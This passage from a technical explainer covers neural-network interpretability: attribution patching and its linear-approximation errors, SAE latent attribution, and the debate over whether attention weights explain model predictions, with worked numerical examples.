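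Contrasting prompts are attractive when available, but Li and Janson note that each task needs its own carefully built pairs, and that such pairs may be impossible to build for some behaviours.

### The choice of target

The target also needs to be chosen carefully. Suppose a model is choosing between two verbs. If the right verb's logit is 6 higher than the other's, its probability is 99.8%, and reducing the gap by 2 lowers it only to 98.2%. If the gap is 1, the same reduction lowers the probability from 73% to 27%. Measured by probability, a unit with the same effect on the logits would look trivial on the first prompt and decisive on the second.

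*How to use and interpret activation patching* favours the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. It notes that most effects add up roughly linearly in logits, while probability exaggerates effects near a threshold. The log-probability of the right answer flattens out once the model is nearly certain. It also doesn't control for changes that raise both logits together, which the difference cancels.

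Logit differences still include any fixed bias toward one of the answers. Nanda found that such a bias in GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit, when the total difference on the task is only about 3. Averaging over pairs of prompts with the names swapped removes this bias.

Sometimes there is no obvious wrong answer to subtract. In ADAG, the system that describes groups of neurons, Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits as the target. A neuron that raises one of these logits by 2 and lowers another by 2 would score zero. ADAG also computes each neuron's contribution to each logit separately, but only for neurons whose score for the sum passed the threshold. The separate contributions matter because Arora and colleagues often saw units that responded to similar parts of the input but pushed the output in opposite directions.

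### Deriving attribution patching

Activation patching is the direct way to measure a unit against a contrasting prompt. We run the network on the original prompt, replace the unit's activation hᵢ with its value hᵢ′ from the contrasting prompt, recompute everything after it and see how the target changes. This takes one forward pass per unit. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token.

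Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, avoids these runs. Hold every other activation in the layer fixed and treat the target as a function of hᵢ alone. Near the original activation, its graph is close to a straight line:

g(hᵢ′) ≈ g(hᵢ) + (hᵢ′ − hᵢ) × ∂g/∂hᵢ

Subtracting g(hᵢ) from both sides gives the estimated effect of the replacement:

change in target ≈ (hᵢ′ − hᵢ) × ∂g/∂hᵢ

The unit's contribution relative to the baseline is the same quantity with the sign reversed, (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∂g/∂hᵢ. If we set hᵢ′ to zero, this is gradient times activation.

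One backward pass is enough because every hypothetical replacement starts from the same unmodified run, so we only need the slopes at that one point. Backpropagation computes them together, starting from the target and using each layer's slopes to compute those of the layer before. Two forward passes supply the activations on the two prompts, and the rest is subtraction and multiplication. Nanda estimates a speedup of about 30,000 times for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

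Scores from the same layer can be added, but adding scores across layers would count some effects twice. If an early unit acts on the output through a later one, both units' scores include that effect.

### Three neurons and a verb

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) explains the method using subject-verb agreement. The verb should be "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". Here the plural prompt is the original, and the target is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The table shows three neurons with invented activations and slopes.

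| Neuron | Activation, plural | Activation, singular | Slope | Score against singular prompt | Score against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Neuron A detects the subject's number very well but has no effect on the verb. Neuron B pushes the model towards "are" equally on both prompts, so it can't be what makes the model switch verbs. Only neuron C both responds to the subject's number and affects the verb. Its score is (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, so replacing its plural activation with its singular one should lower the preference for "are" by about 2.

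B ranks first when the baseline is zero. B does raise the preference for "are" on this prompt, so the ranking is correct, but a researcher looking for the neurons that handle agreement would start with the wrong one.

### When the straight line fails

Attribution patching has the same weakness as gradient times activation, which failed on the saturated network. Suppose the later layers cap C at 4, so that it contributes 0.5 × min(C, 4) to the target. At C = 5 the score is zero, although replacing 5 with 1 lowers the target by 1.5. If we start from the singular prompt, where C = 1, the slope is 0.5 and the estimated effect of raising C to 5 is 2, which is higher than the actual effect of 1.5.

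A straight-line estimate can miss the effect of units that feed into an attention head's softmax, because the softmax is nearly flat when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching, which relies on this estimate, missed many such units. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the straight-line estimate only for the layers after that.

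They also describe a less obvious failure, which occurs when a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the target by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To catch such cases, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting scores.

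The errors can be large. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) checked the estimates on 14 model and task combinations. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, and it tended to be worst on factual recall. They traced most of this error to the part of the network after the component, whose curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function.

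The largest part of the error is usually ½(hᵢ′ − hᵢ)² times the curvature, so doubling the change in activation quadruples this part. Zhang and Wang add this term to the estimate as a correction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error from 20% to 8% on a task like Nanda's, but only from 53% to 51% on factual recall. In a smaller model, Pythia-410M, the changes in activation were so large that the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%. It would not change the estimate for the capped neuron above, whose curvature at 5 is zero. It also requires a separate computation for each component, so Zhang and Wang recommend it only for components whose estimates look unreliable.

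### Units that could and units that did

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, apply the distinction between sensitivity and contribution to SAE latents. They wanted to know which latents had led an OpenAI model to produce a bad response. They argue that the gradient identifies the latents that could do most to cause a completion, so it is the better guide to which ones to steer with. Attribution identifies the latents that did most to cause it, and these must also be active on the prompt.

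Their score for latent i at token t of the prompt is

scoreᵢ,ₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the layer's activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, dᵢ is the latent's direction, and · is the dot product, which measures how far one vector extends along another. The vector gₜ is the gradient of the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the completion. The minus sign makes a score positive if the latent made the completion more likely. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the SAE's encoder and measures the activation vector along the latent's direction. A latent can therefore have a nonzero score even when the SAE would leave it off.

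In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) use both quantities in one procedure for image models. They look for the SAE latents in individual image patches that support a latent describing the whole image. To choose them, they multiply activation by slope, which rules out latents absent from the image. They then combine the chosen latents' directions into one steering direction, weighting each by its slope alone.

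Dupre la Tour and Mossing prefer to score completions that the model itself sampled. We can compute a score for any text, including a reply from a person or another model. But if the model didn't produce the text, nothing inside the model caused it to appear. The score would then show which active latents made the text more or less likely, and for a very unlikely text, most of them might have made it less likely.

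Even for a sampled completion, many high-scoring latents may have little to do with the behaviour of interest. A latent for medical topics could make a harmful answer to a medical question more likely, but it would do the same for a good answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract their scores. If the medical latent scores 3 for both, its difference is 0. If a latent for outrage scores 1 for the harmful answer and −0.5 for the good one, its difference is 1.5.

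Unlike the contrast between "key" and "keys", which changes the prompt and keeps the target the same, this one keeps the prompt the same and changes the completion. The activations on the prompt are identical for both completions, so only the slopes differ. Subtracting the scores is thus equivalent to using the difference in the two completions' log-probabilities as the target, much like a logit difference for whole responses. The result doesn't distinguish a latent that promoted the bad answer from one that only made the good answer less likely.

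### Averaging over tokens and inputs

A score from a single prompt reflects incidental details of its wording, so researchers usually combine scores from many prompts. This is easy for SAE latents and neurons because the same units exist at every token of every prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over all the tokens of a prompt and then over many pairs of completions.

But positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose we also score neuron C on the singular prompt, with the plural one as the baseline and the same target. Its score is (1 − 5) × 0.5 = −2, so the average over the two prompts is 0, which makes the neuron that handles agreement seem to do nothing. We can avoid this by defining the target as the right verb minus the wrong one. This reverses the slope on the singular prompt, so C scores 2 on both.

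Another solution is to average absolute values. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and Kramár and colleagues do this across pairs of prompts, and Gu and colleagues do it across image patches. The average shows how much a unit is involved but not whether it promotes or suppresses the behaviour. Random errors also no longer cancel, so a unit with noisy scores can look important. Signed averages suit a search for units that consistently promote a behaviour. Han and colleagues, for instance, add up signed scores across examples and keep only neurons with positive totals.

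Cancellation may be modest in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scored the connections between components separately at each token position in five models. When the signed scores were added up, 7–13% of their total size cancelled out. The last position, where the model makes its prediction, accounted for 64–74% of that total. Han and colleagues score neurons only at this position, which is efficient but would miss a neuron that detects the plural at the word "keys" and passes the information on.

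Averaging can also hide units that matter only occasionally. Kramár and colleagues found a few that had a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they responded to a particular name.

Averaging does not remove systematic errors either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's error for a given component tends to be in the same direction across prompts. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error. Because the direction is consistent, the error is easier to correct. They measured the true effects on a few prompts and added each component's typical error to its average score, which reduced the error on factual recall by 75–79%.

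### Neurons, heads or latents

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show that the overlap in top-scoring units between examples depends heavily on the kind of unit. They scored units in five language models on six tasks, first using attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units and then using single neurons. For each example, they took the top 10% of units and checked what share of these also ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and blocks and 3.9% for neurons.

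The high-scoring heads and blocks were largely the same for every task, however, which weakens the case for choosing them over neurons. Removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's set did. With neurons, a task's own set mattered far more than any other. High-scoring heads and blocks may therefore be little more than the parts the model always needs, while high-scoring neurons are specific to a task but vary from one example to the next. These figures are from an integrated-gradients method. When Li and Subramani used RelP instead, the sets of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by only 23%, less than the 56% overlap between different tasks under integrated gradients.

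Attribution patching is also less accurate when a replacement changes more at once. Nanda found that it works well for the outputs of single heads but badly for the whole residual stream. A head's score is the sum over the entries of its output vector, so opposite effects within a head can cancel.

Neurons are small units, but there are hundreds of thousands of them. It also matters where in the MLP block one measures. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer neurons than individual entries of the block's output vector to account for the model's behaviour.

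SAE latents are even more numerous, but Kramár and colleagues cite SAEs with only 10 to 20 active latents per token for a layer of 500 neurons. A latent that is off for both prompts scores zero, so the list to examine is short. The list may be incomplete, though, because of the SAE's reconstruction errors. In their comparison, Arora and colleagues treat the part that the SAE misses as a separate unit, which can receive a high score but has no interpretation.

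## Attention weights as scores and as feature weights

Researchers calculate all the scores described so far from outside the network. Many networks also compute weights for their own features while they run, and people often read these weights as importance scores. An attention weight is a factor that the network computes from the current input and multiplies into some of its features before later layers use them. The parts that compute it learn from the task along with the rest of the network, so Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, class attention as a "joint" method of interpretation and gradient-based scores as "post-hoc".

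An attribution score is computed for a chosen output, so the same unit can score 3 for "cat" and −2 for "dog". The model computes an attention weight before it produces any output, so the weight is the same for every class, and it is normally positive.

An attention weight also covers only one step of the computation. Suppose two units have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their activations are 1 and 20, and the later layers add up the weighted values. The units contribute 0.9 and 2, so the unit with the lower weight contributes more than twice as much.

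### Weighting channels

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, designed a small block that weights the channels of an image network. It takes a feature map with C channels and works in three steps:

1. Squeeze: average each channel over all positions, which gives a list z of C numbers.
2. Excitation: turn this list into one factor per channel, s = σ(W₂ ReLU(W₁z)).
3. Scaling: multiply every activation in channel c by its factor s_c.

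W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. The first shortens the list, usually to a sixteenth of its length, and the second restores it. The sigmoid function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax weights, these factors don't have to sum to one, so the block can give many channels high weights at once. The result is the reweighting g(w ⊙ h) from the first section, except that the network computes a new w for every image.

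Adding these blocks to the image classifier ResNet-50 lowered its error on ImageNet from 24.80% to 23.29%, while increasing computation by 0.26% and parameters by about 10%. Networks with these blocks also won the 2017 ImageNet competition.

Extra parameters alone don't seem to explain the gain. When Hu and colleagues shortened the list only to half its length, the network grew from 28.1 to 45.7 million parameters, but its error stayed at 22.3%. These tests used a longer training schedule, under which the plain network's error was 23.30%. The form of the weighting matters, since replacing the sigmoid with a ReLU, which leaves the number of parameters unchanged, raised the error to 23.47%, slightly worse than with no blocks.

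A channel's factor may not measure the channel's importance, although *Concurrent Spatial and Channel Squeeze & Excitation in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2018) describes it as indicating how important the channel is. A channel with an activation of 5 and a constant factor of 0.8 passes on a value of 4, and so does one with an activation of 10 and a constant factor of 0.4, so two networks could compute exactly the same function with different factors. A change in a channel's factor from one image to the next is more informative than the factor's size, but even that doesn't show what the later layers do with the channel.

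Some of the factors hardly matter. Hu and colleagues found that removing the blocks from the last stage of the network raised top-5 error by less than 0.1 points. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring ones. The design is still in use, and *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) builds on both the original block and a lighter version that replaces the two matrices with a small convolution along the list of channels.

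### Weighting positions with an Attention Branch Network

A channel factor applies to the whole image. The Attention Branch Network (ABN) of Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Branch Network*, instead gives each position its own factor and applies it to all channels. It works as follows:

1. Cut an ordinary classifier in two. The early part turns the image into a feature map h.
2. Feed h into a side branch, which produces one map per class. Averaging each map over its positions, followed by a softmax, gives the branch's own prediction of the class.
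3. Merge the class maps into a single map with a learned weighted sum, and apply a sigmoid. This gives M, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each position.
4. Multiply the features at each position by M or by 1 + M.
5. Feed the result into the late part of the classifier, which makes the final prediction.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for the branch's prediction and one for the final prediction.

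In step 4, multiplying by M can erase a region, because the features nearly vanish wherever M is close to 0. Multiplying by 1 + M instead leaves those features almost unchanged and at most doubles the others.

The class maps in step 2 resemble attributions because each belongs to one class. Merging them loses this information, so if a photograph shows a dog and a ball, M may highlight both without showing which region supports which class.

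Fukui and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. For ResNets of increasing depth, the table gives the plain network's error rate and how many percentage points each version lowered it by.

| Network | Error without attention | Reduction with M | Reduction with 1 + M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 31.47% | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| ResNet32 | 30.13% | 1.79 | 2.22 |
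| ResNet44 | 25.90% | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| ResNet56 | 25.61% | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| ResNet110 | 24.14% | 0.86 | 1.32 |

Both versions had a lower error than the plain network at every depth. The deepest network had an error of 23.28% with M and 22.82% with 1 + M. The 1 + M version did better than M on all of the five networks except ResNet44, and it became the default. On ImageNet, it lowered the error of ResNet152 from 22.19% to 21.37%. The gain was much larger on a dataset of car photographs, where ResNet101 recognized 97.1% of car models with the branch and 90.2% without it.

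These were good results for 2018, but they don't show that the map caused them. The branch adds parameters, and its loss gives the early layers a second training signal, which could improve the features even if they weren't multiplied by M. A fair comparison would keep the branch and its loss but hold M constant, and Fukui and colleagues report no such test. Differences in training can also change the error by more than ABN's gain of 1.32 points. Hu and colleagues report an error of 26.88% for a plain ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, which is 2.74 points above the baseline in the table.

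*Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2024) lists ABN among the methods that use explanations to augment intermediate features. The description fits loosely, because the network computes M before it makes the prediction that M is supposed to explain.

### Editing the map by hand

Because the attention map M is part of the computation, a person can edit it and see how the output changes. In *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map*, Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues (2019) took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet152 with an attention branch had misclassified. They enlarged each 14 × 14 map to the size of its photograph, edited it by hand to highlight the correct object, shrank it again and reran the late part of the network. In one photograph, the original map highlighted a football, and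 the network predicted "soccer ball". Moving the highlight to the dog beside it changed the prediction to "Dalmatian".

The edits corrected 16.8% of the photographs. Top-5 error fell from 19.0% to 15.8%.

This shows that M influences the prediction, which a heatmap computed afterwards cannot do. It is weaker evidence that M causes the errors. The editors knew the correct labels, and every photograph was misclassified to begin with, so the edits could only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged. The experiment included no comparison with random edits and no test of how often similar edits spoil a correct prediction. More than four fifths of the photographs remained misclassified even after a person edited the map to highlight the right object. This is less surprising if the network used ABN's default weighting of 1 + M, because erasing a highlight then only returns the features to their original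 strength.

Mitsuhara and colleagues also used edited maps for training. They added a term to the loss that penalizes the distance between the network's map M and the edited map M′:

loss = branch loss + final loss + γ × ‖M′ − M‖

The constant γ sets the weight of the new term. Training updated only the two branches, and the early layers stayed frozen. For ImageNet, 43 people edited 30,917 maps, and error on the 100 hardest classes fell only from 31.16% to 30.88%.

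The maps helped more when the network had little else to learn from. For bird photographs, Mitsuhara and colleagues built the maps from circles that people had drawn around the parts they needed to tell two species apart. A ResNet34 with an attention branch improved from 30.99% to 38.15% accuracy when trained from scratch, but gained only about one point when pretrained on ImageNet. On retinal scans, the best network's accuracy rose from 97.22% to 99.17%, but there were only 201 scans, so the gain amounts to about four of them.

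*Learning from AI* (2023) reverses the arrangement to teach people. By marking each position of an ABN map as 0 or 1 and watching how the classification changes, learners find out which regions an expert would look at.

### Removing the items with the highest weights

In text models, attention weights usually apply to words or sentences. The network represents each item i as a vector hᵢ and gives it a weight αᵢ. The weights come from a softmax, so they sum to one, and the later layers receive only the weighted average

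c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

If the weights rank the items by importance, removing the item with the highest weight should change the output most. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this on networks that classify questions by topic or predict review ratings. They removed items at the last attention layer before classification, so the test concerns hidden vectors rather than the original words. To remove an item, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others until they summed to one again. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without this rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, and the classifier would receive inputs unlike those in training.

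They first removed one item at a time, either the one with the highest weight or a random one. Removing the top item usually had the larger effect. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the network's decision. These networks weighted whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per document, so the top sentence was often a good part of the text.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Removing item i moves the average by

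αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (c − hᵢ)

The first factor grows with the attention weight, so the top item tends to matter more. The second is the difference between the average and the item's own vector. If every sentence in a question about football indicates "sports", the vectors all point the same way, this difference is small, and removing even a sentence with a weight of 0.5 can leave the decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith suggest this kind of redundancy as a partial explanation. As in the example of the two rocks and the bottle, the unchanged decisions don't prove that the top sentence contributed nothing.

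Their second test handles redundancy better. They removed items one at a time, in order of importance, until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, ranking by the slope of the decision's probability with respect to each weight, and ranking by the product of slope and weight.

Sixteen of their models had an encoder, a stage before the attention layer that mixes information from neighbouring items into each vector. In ten of these, the slopes gave a smaller decision-changing set than the attention weights for more than half of the documents. In all sixteen, the slopes gave the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention weights did. The product of slope and weight often required slightly fewer removals than the slope alone. The slope measures how far an item's vector points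 in the direction that favours the decision, which the attention weight does not measure.

In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the slopes or better. The encoder seems to cause much of the problem. A recurrent encoder, which passes information along the whole text, can spread the evidence over many vectors. Some models with recurrent encoders kept their decision until most of the items had been removed. Models whose encoder mixed only nearby words changed their decisions sooner.

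Serrano and Smith don't treat the slopes as a gold standard, since an even smaller set might exist. They also note that their test counts only changes in the winning class and covers only text classification and the final attention layer.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights show which input words were responsible for a prediction. They argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Most of their models used a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions.

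For the first condition, they correlated the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. The average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. For simple models that process each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, so noise in the measure can't fully explain the lower correlations.

For the second, they held everything else in the model fixed and changed the weights. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value, and found a set that emphasized "was" instead. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights "waste"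 is misleading. Such alternatives existed for many documents in every dataset. The main exception was medical records of patients with diabetes, where a few indicative words determine the prediction and moving attention away from them changed the output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They objected first that a trained part of the model computes the weights, so replacing them by hand, separately for each document, doesn't show that any trained model would produce the replacements. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. A typical film review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so we should expect many weightings to give the same result.

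They also questioned the test cases. When they forced all attention weights to be equal, the model's F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) went from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, by contrast, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then checked whether the learned weights carry useful information. They trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and combined its results using weights from different sources. The table gives F1 scores.

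| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

To answer the first objection, they trained the adversarial model in the last row, a complete model meant to copy the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each document. On three of the four datasets, the simple network did much worse with the adversarial weights than with the original ones.

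The table shows that trained attention picks out words useful for the task. It doesn't show that the original model relied on those words, just as a classifier trained on a few selected filters doesn't show that the original network used them. The two papers are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their alternative weights may also be valid explanations, and that gradients are not the ground truth. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that models with different attention can make the same predictions, and warn researchers against expecting "one true, faithful" interpretation from the weights.

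They attribute the remaining disagreement to different meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one describes what the model did. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives a practical criterion for faithfulness: removing the parts that the explanation names should damage performance in proportion. Attention weights are often plausible without being faithful. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concludes that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them, such as gradients or LRP.

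Attention weights are more defensible as scores for hidden vectors than for words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) found that in both LSTMs and transformers, the weights correlated more strongly with the gradient-based importance of the vectors they multiply than with that of the words at the same positions. Each vector drew on many words, so a high weight on the fifth vector is weak evidence that the fifth word mattered. Forcing most weights to zero lowered their correlation with word importance, although one might expect it to make attention easier to interpret.

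### Attention weights in transformers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the early studies mostly concerned classifiers. A transformer language model has many attention heads in every layer. Each head computes its own weighted average of value vectors, which it derives from the residual stream at each token position.

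Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, work out how much each token adds to the result. If o is the output of the attention layer and vⱼ is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix, then

contribution of token j = αⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(o, vⱼ)

The three factors are the attention weight, the relative length of the value vector, and how closely its direction matches that of the output. The contributions sum to one over all tokens and heads, and a token's contribution is negative when its value vector points away from the output.

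In a layer with one head and three tokens, we can write the value vectors as single numbers if they all lie along one line.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.14 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

The output is 1, so the last column also gives the contributions. The first token receives 70% of the attention and contributes −14%.

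In real models, the first token of a text often receives a great deal of attention although its value vector adds little to the output. Such tokens are known as attention sinks. Researchers had regarded them as places where heads put excess attention. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks also suppress weak signals, because their value vectors point against those of the other tokens.

One study compared four ways of ranking tokens by removing tokens' value vectors in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measuring how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking. Multiplying them by the length of the value vector improved the ranking, dividing by the length of the output helped a little more, and also including direction gave the best results. The removals excluded attention sinks, so the comparison applies only to ordinary tokens.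 The formula also measures only a token's contribution to the attention layer's output, which can be large without affecting the model's final answer.

Adding up attention over many layers doesn't solve the problem. The best-known way to do so is attention rollout, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a product over layers,

rollout = Π (A + I) / 2

where A is a layer's table of attention weights and I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the residual stream. Since the value vectors don't appear in this formula, rollout would still give the first token in the example a high score.

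The same mismatch occurs when the weights apply to whole layers. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studies a transformer in which each block receives a weighted mix of earlier outputs, with weights that the network computes. In the mix that enters the MLP blocks, the output of the current group of layers had 60% of the weight, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.25. The original token embedding had less than half as much weight, but removing it lowered the log-probability by 6.38. Removing a third source, which had 8.5% to 9.9% of the weight, had no detectable effect. Some of the damage from removing the embedding may come from giving later layers inputs they never normally receive, but that wouldn't explain why removing the third source had no detectable effect.

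Attention weights are still convenient to intervene on. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same operation as Serrano and Smith to the written reasoning of language models. To estimate how much a later step depends on an earlier one, it sets the attention to the earlier step to zero in every head of a block and scales up the remaining weights. The score is based on the resulting change in the output, so the method doesn't assume that larger attention weights indicate greater importance. The score is approximate because the steps in between already contain information from the removed step.

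## Training with features weighted by their attributions

*Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* scales the network's features by factors taken from LRP scores, rather than learning to compute the factors as an attention module does. It scales the features only during training.

The researchers tested this on few-shot classification, in which a network must classify images from classes that were not in its training data. Each test task has five new classes, with either one labelled image per class (1-shot) or five (5-shot), so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They trained the networks on miniImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The harder tests were cross-domain, with photographs of birds, cars, places or plants from other datasets.

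### Predict, score, scale, predict again

Let h be the features that enter the network's final classifier. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network and record its prediction p.
2. Start from the class scores and run LRP back to h, which gives one relevance score per feature.
3. Divide the scores by the largest absolute score, so that the results, R, lie between −1 and 1.
4. Set w = 1 + R and multiply the features by these factors, which gives w ⊙ h.
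5. Feed the scaled features to the same classifier to get a second prediction, p_w.
6. Update the network to reduce a weighted sum of two losses,

loss = ξ × L(y, p) + λ × L(y, p_w)

Here y is the correct class and L is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The constants ξ and λ set the weight of each loss.

Step 4 resembles the Attention Branch Network, which multiplies features by 1 + M, but M is never negative, so that network can only amplify features. With w = 1 + R, a feature that counted against the class shrinks, and one with a score of −1 is set to zero. The method adds no parameters to the network.

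The paper describes the scores in two ways, as scores for each label and as scores for the predicted class. Both descriptions could fit RelationNet, one of the three models tested, because it pairs the new image with each class in turn and so has separate features for each. The paper's argument for why the method works is about the predicted class.

The cross attention network, another of the models, needed an extra step. It compares images by cosine similarity, which was positive for every class, and LRP would therefore have produced similar scores for all of them. The researchers first convert the similarities into probabilities and then start LRP from

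R_c = log((K − 1) × P_c / (1 − P_c))

where K is the number of classes and P_c is the probability of class c. This quantity is zero when the probability equals that of a random guess. With five classes, a probability of 0.5 gives 1.39 and a probability of 0.05 gives −1.56.

The two losses also needed balancing. RelationNet and the third model, a graph neural network, had trouble converging and gained little when trained on the second loss alone. The researchers think this happened because a poor classifier's scores make little sense and interfere with its early training. They therefore kept the ordinary loss for these models and gave it twice the weight of the second in the 1-shot setting. The cross attention network used only the second loss (ξ = 0), because its cosine classifier has no parameters that bad scores could distort. This meant it trained only on predictions from scaled features,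 although its test predictions used unscaled ones.

### What scaling does in a linear classifier

Suppose the final classifier is linear, with features (2, 1, 1) and weights (2, −2, 1) for the predicted class. The features' contributions are 4, −2 and 1, and dividing by the largest gives scores of 1, −0.5 and 0.25.

| Feature | Class weight | Contribution | Factor | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
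| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The logit rises from 3 to 8.25. It could not have fallen. If cᵢ are the contributions and m is the largest of their absolute values, then

new logit = Σ cᵢ × (1 + cᵢ/m) = old logit + Σ cᵢ²/m

The squares are never negative, so the logit of the explained class rises unless every contribution is zero. The step amplifies the network's prediction whether or not it is right.

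This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the loss still compares the second prediction with the correct label. Suppose the example has a second class with weights (0, 2, 0.5). Its logit falls from 2.5 to 1.63, so the first class's lead grows from 0.5 to about 6.6. The cross-entropy then rises from 0.97 to 6.63 if the first class is wrong, and drops from 0.47 to about 0.001 if it is right.

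The researchers' argument follows the first of these cases. An overfitted network often predicts the wrong class with confidence. Scaling then magnifies the features behind the error, and training penalizes those features more heavily than it otherwise would. In the second case, where the network already gets an example right, the second loss adds almost nothing to training. The method therefore works, in the linear case, much like a rule that concentrates training on mistakes.

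The guarantee covers only the explained class's logit. Another class with weights (3, −4, 0) would have a lower logit than the predicted class before reweighting (2) but a higher one afterward (10). When the classifier is nonlinear, as in RelationNet and the graph network, even the explained class's logit can fall.

### Results on few-shot tasks

The table gives accuracy without and with the method for two of the models, all trained on miniImagenet.

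| Test images | RelationNet, 1-shot | RelationNet, 5-shot | Cross attention, 1-shot | Cross attention, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImagenet | 58.31 → 60.06 | 72.72 → 73.63 | 64.66 → 64.65 | 79.61 → 80.89 |
| Birds | 41.98 → 42.44 | 58.75 → 59.30 | 44.91 → 46.23 | 63.09 → 66.58 |
| Cars | 29.32 → 29.65 | 38.91 → 39.19 | 31.44 → 32.66 | 41.46 → 43.86 |
| Places | 50.87 → 50.59 | 66.47 → 66.90 | 56.90 → 56.96 | 72.94 → 74.91 |
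| Plants | 33.53 → 34.80 | 47.40 → 48.09 | 36.57 → 38.23 | 50.45 → 53.25 |

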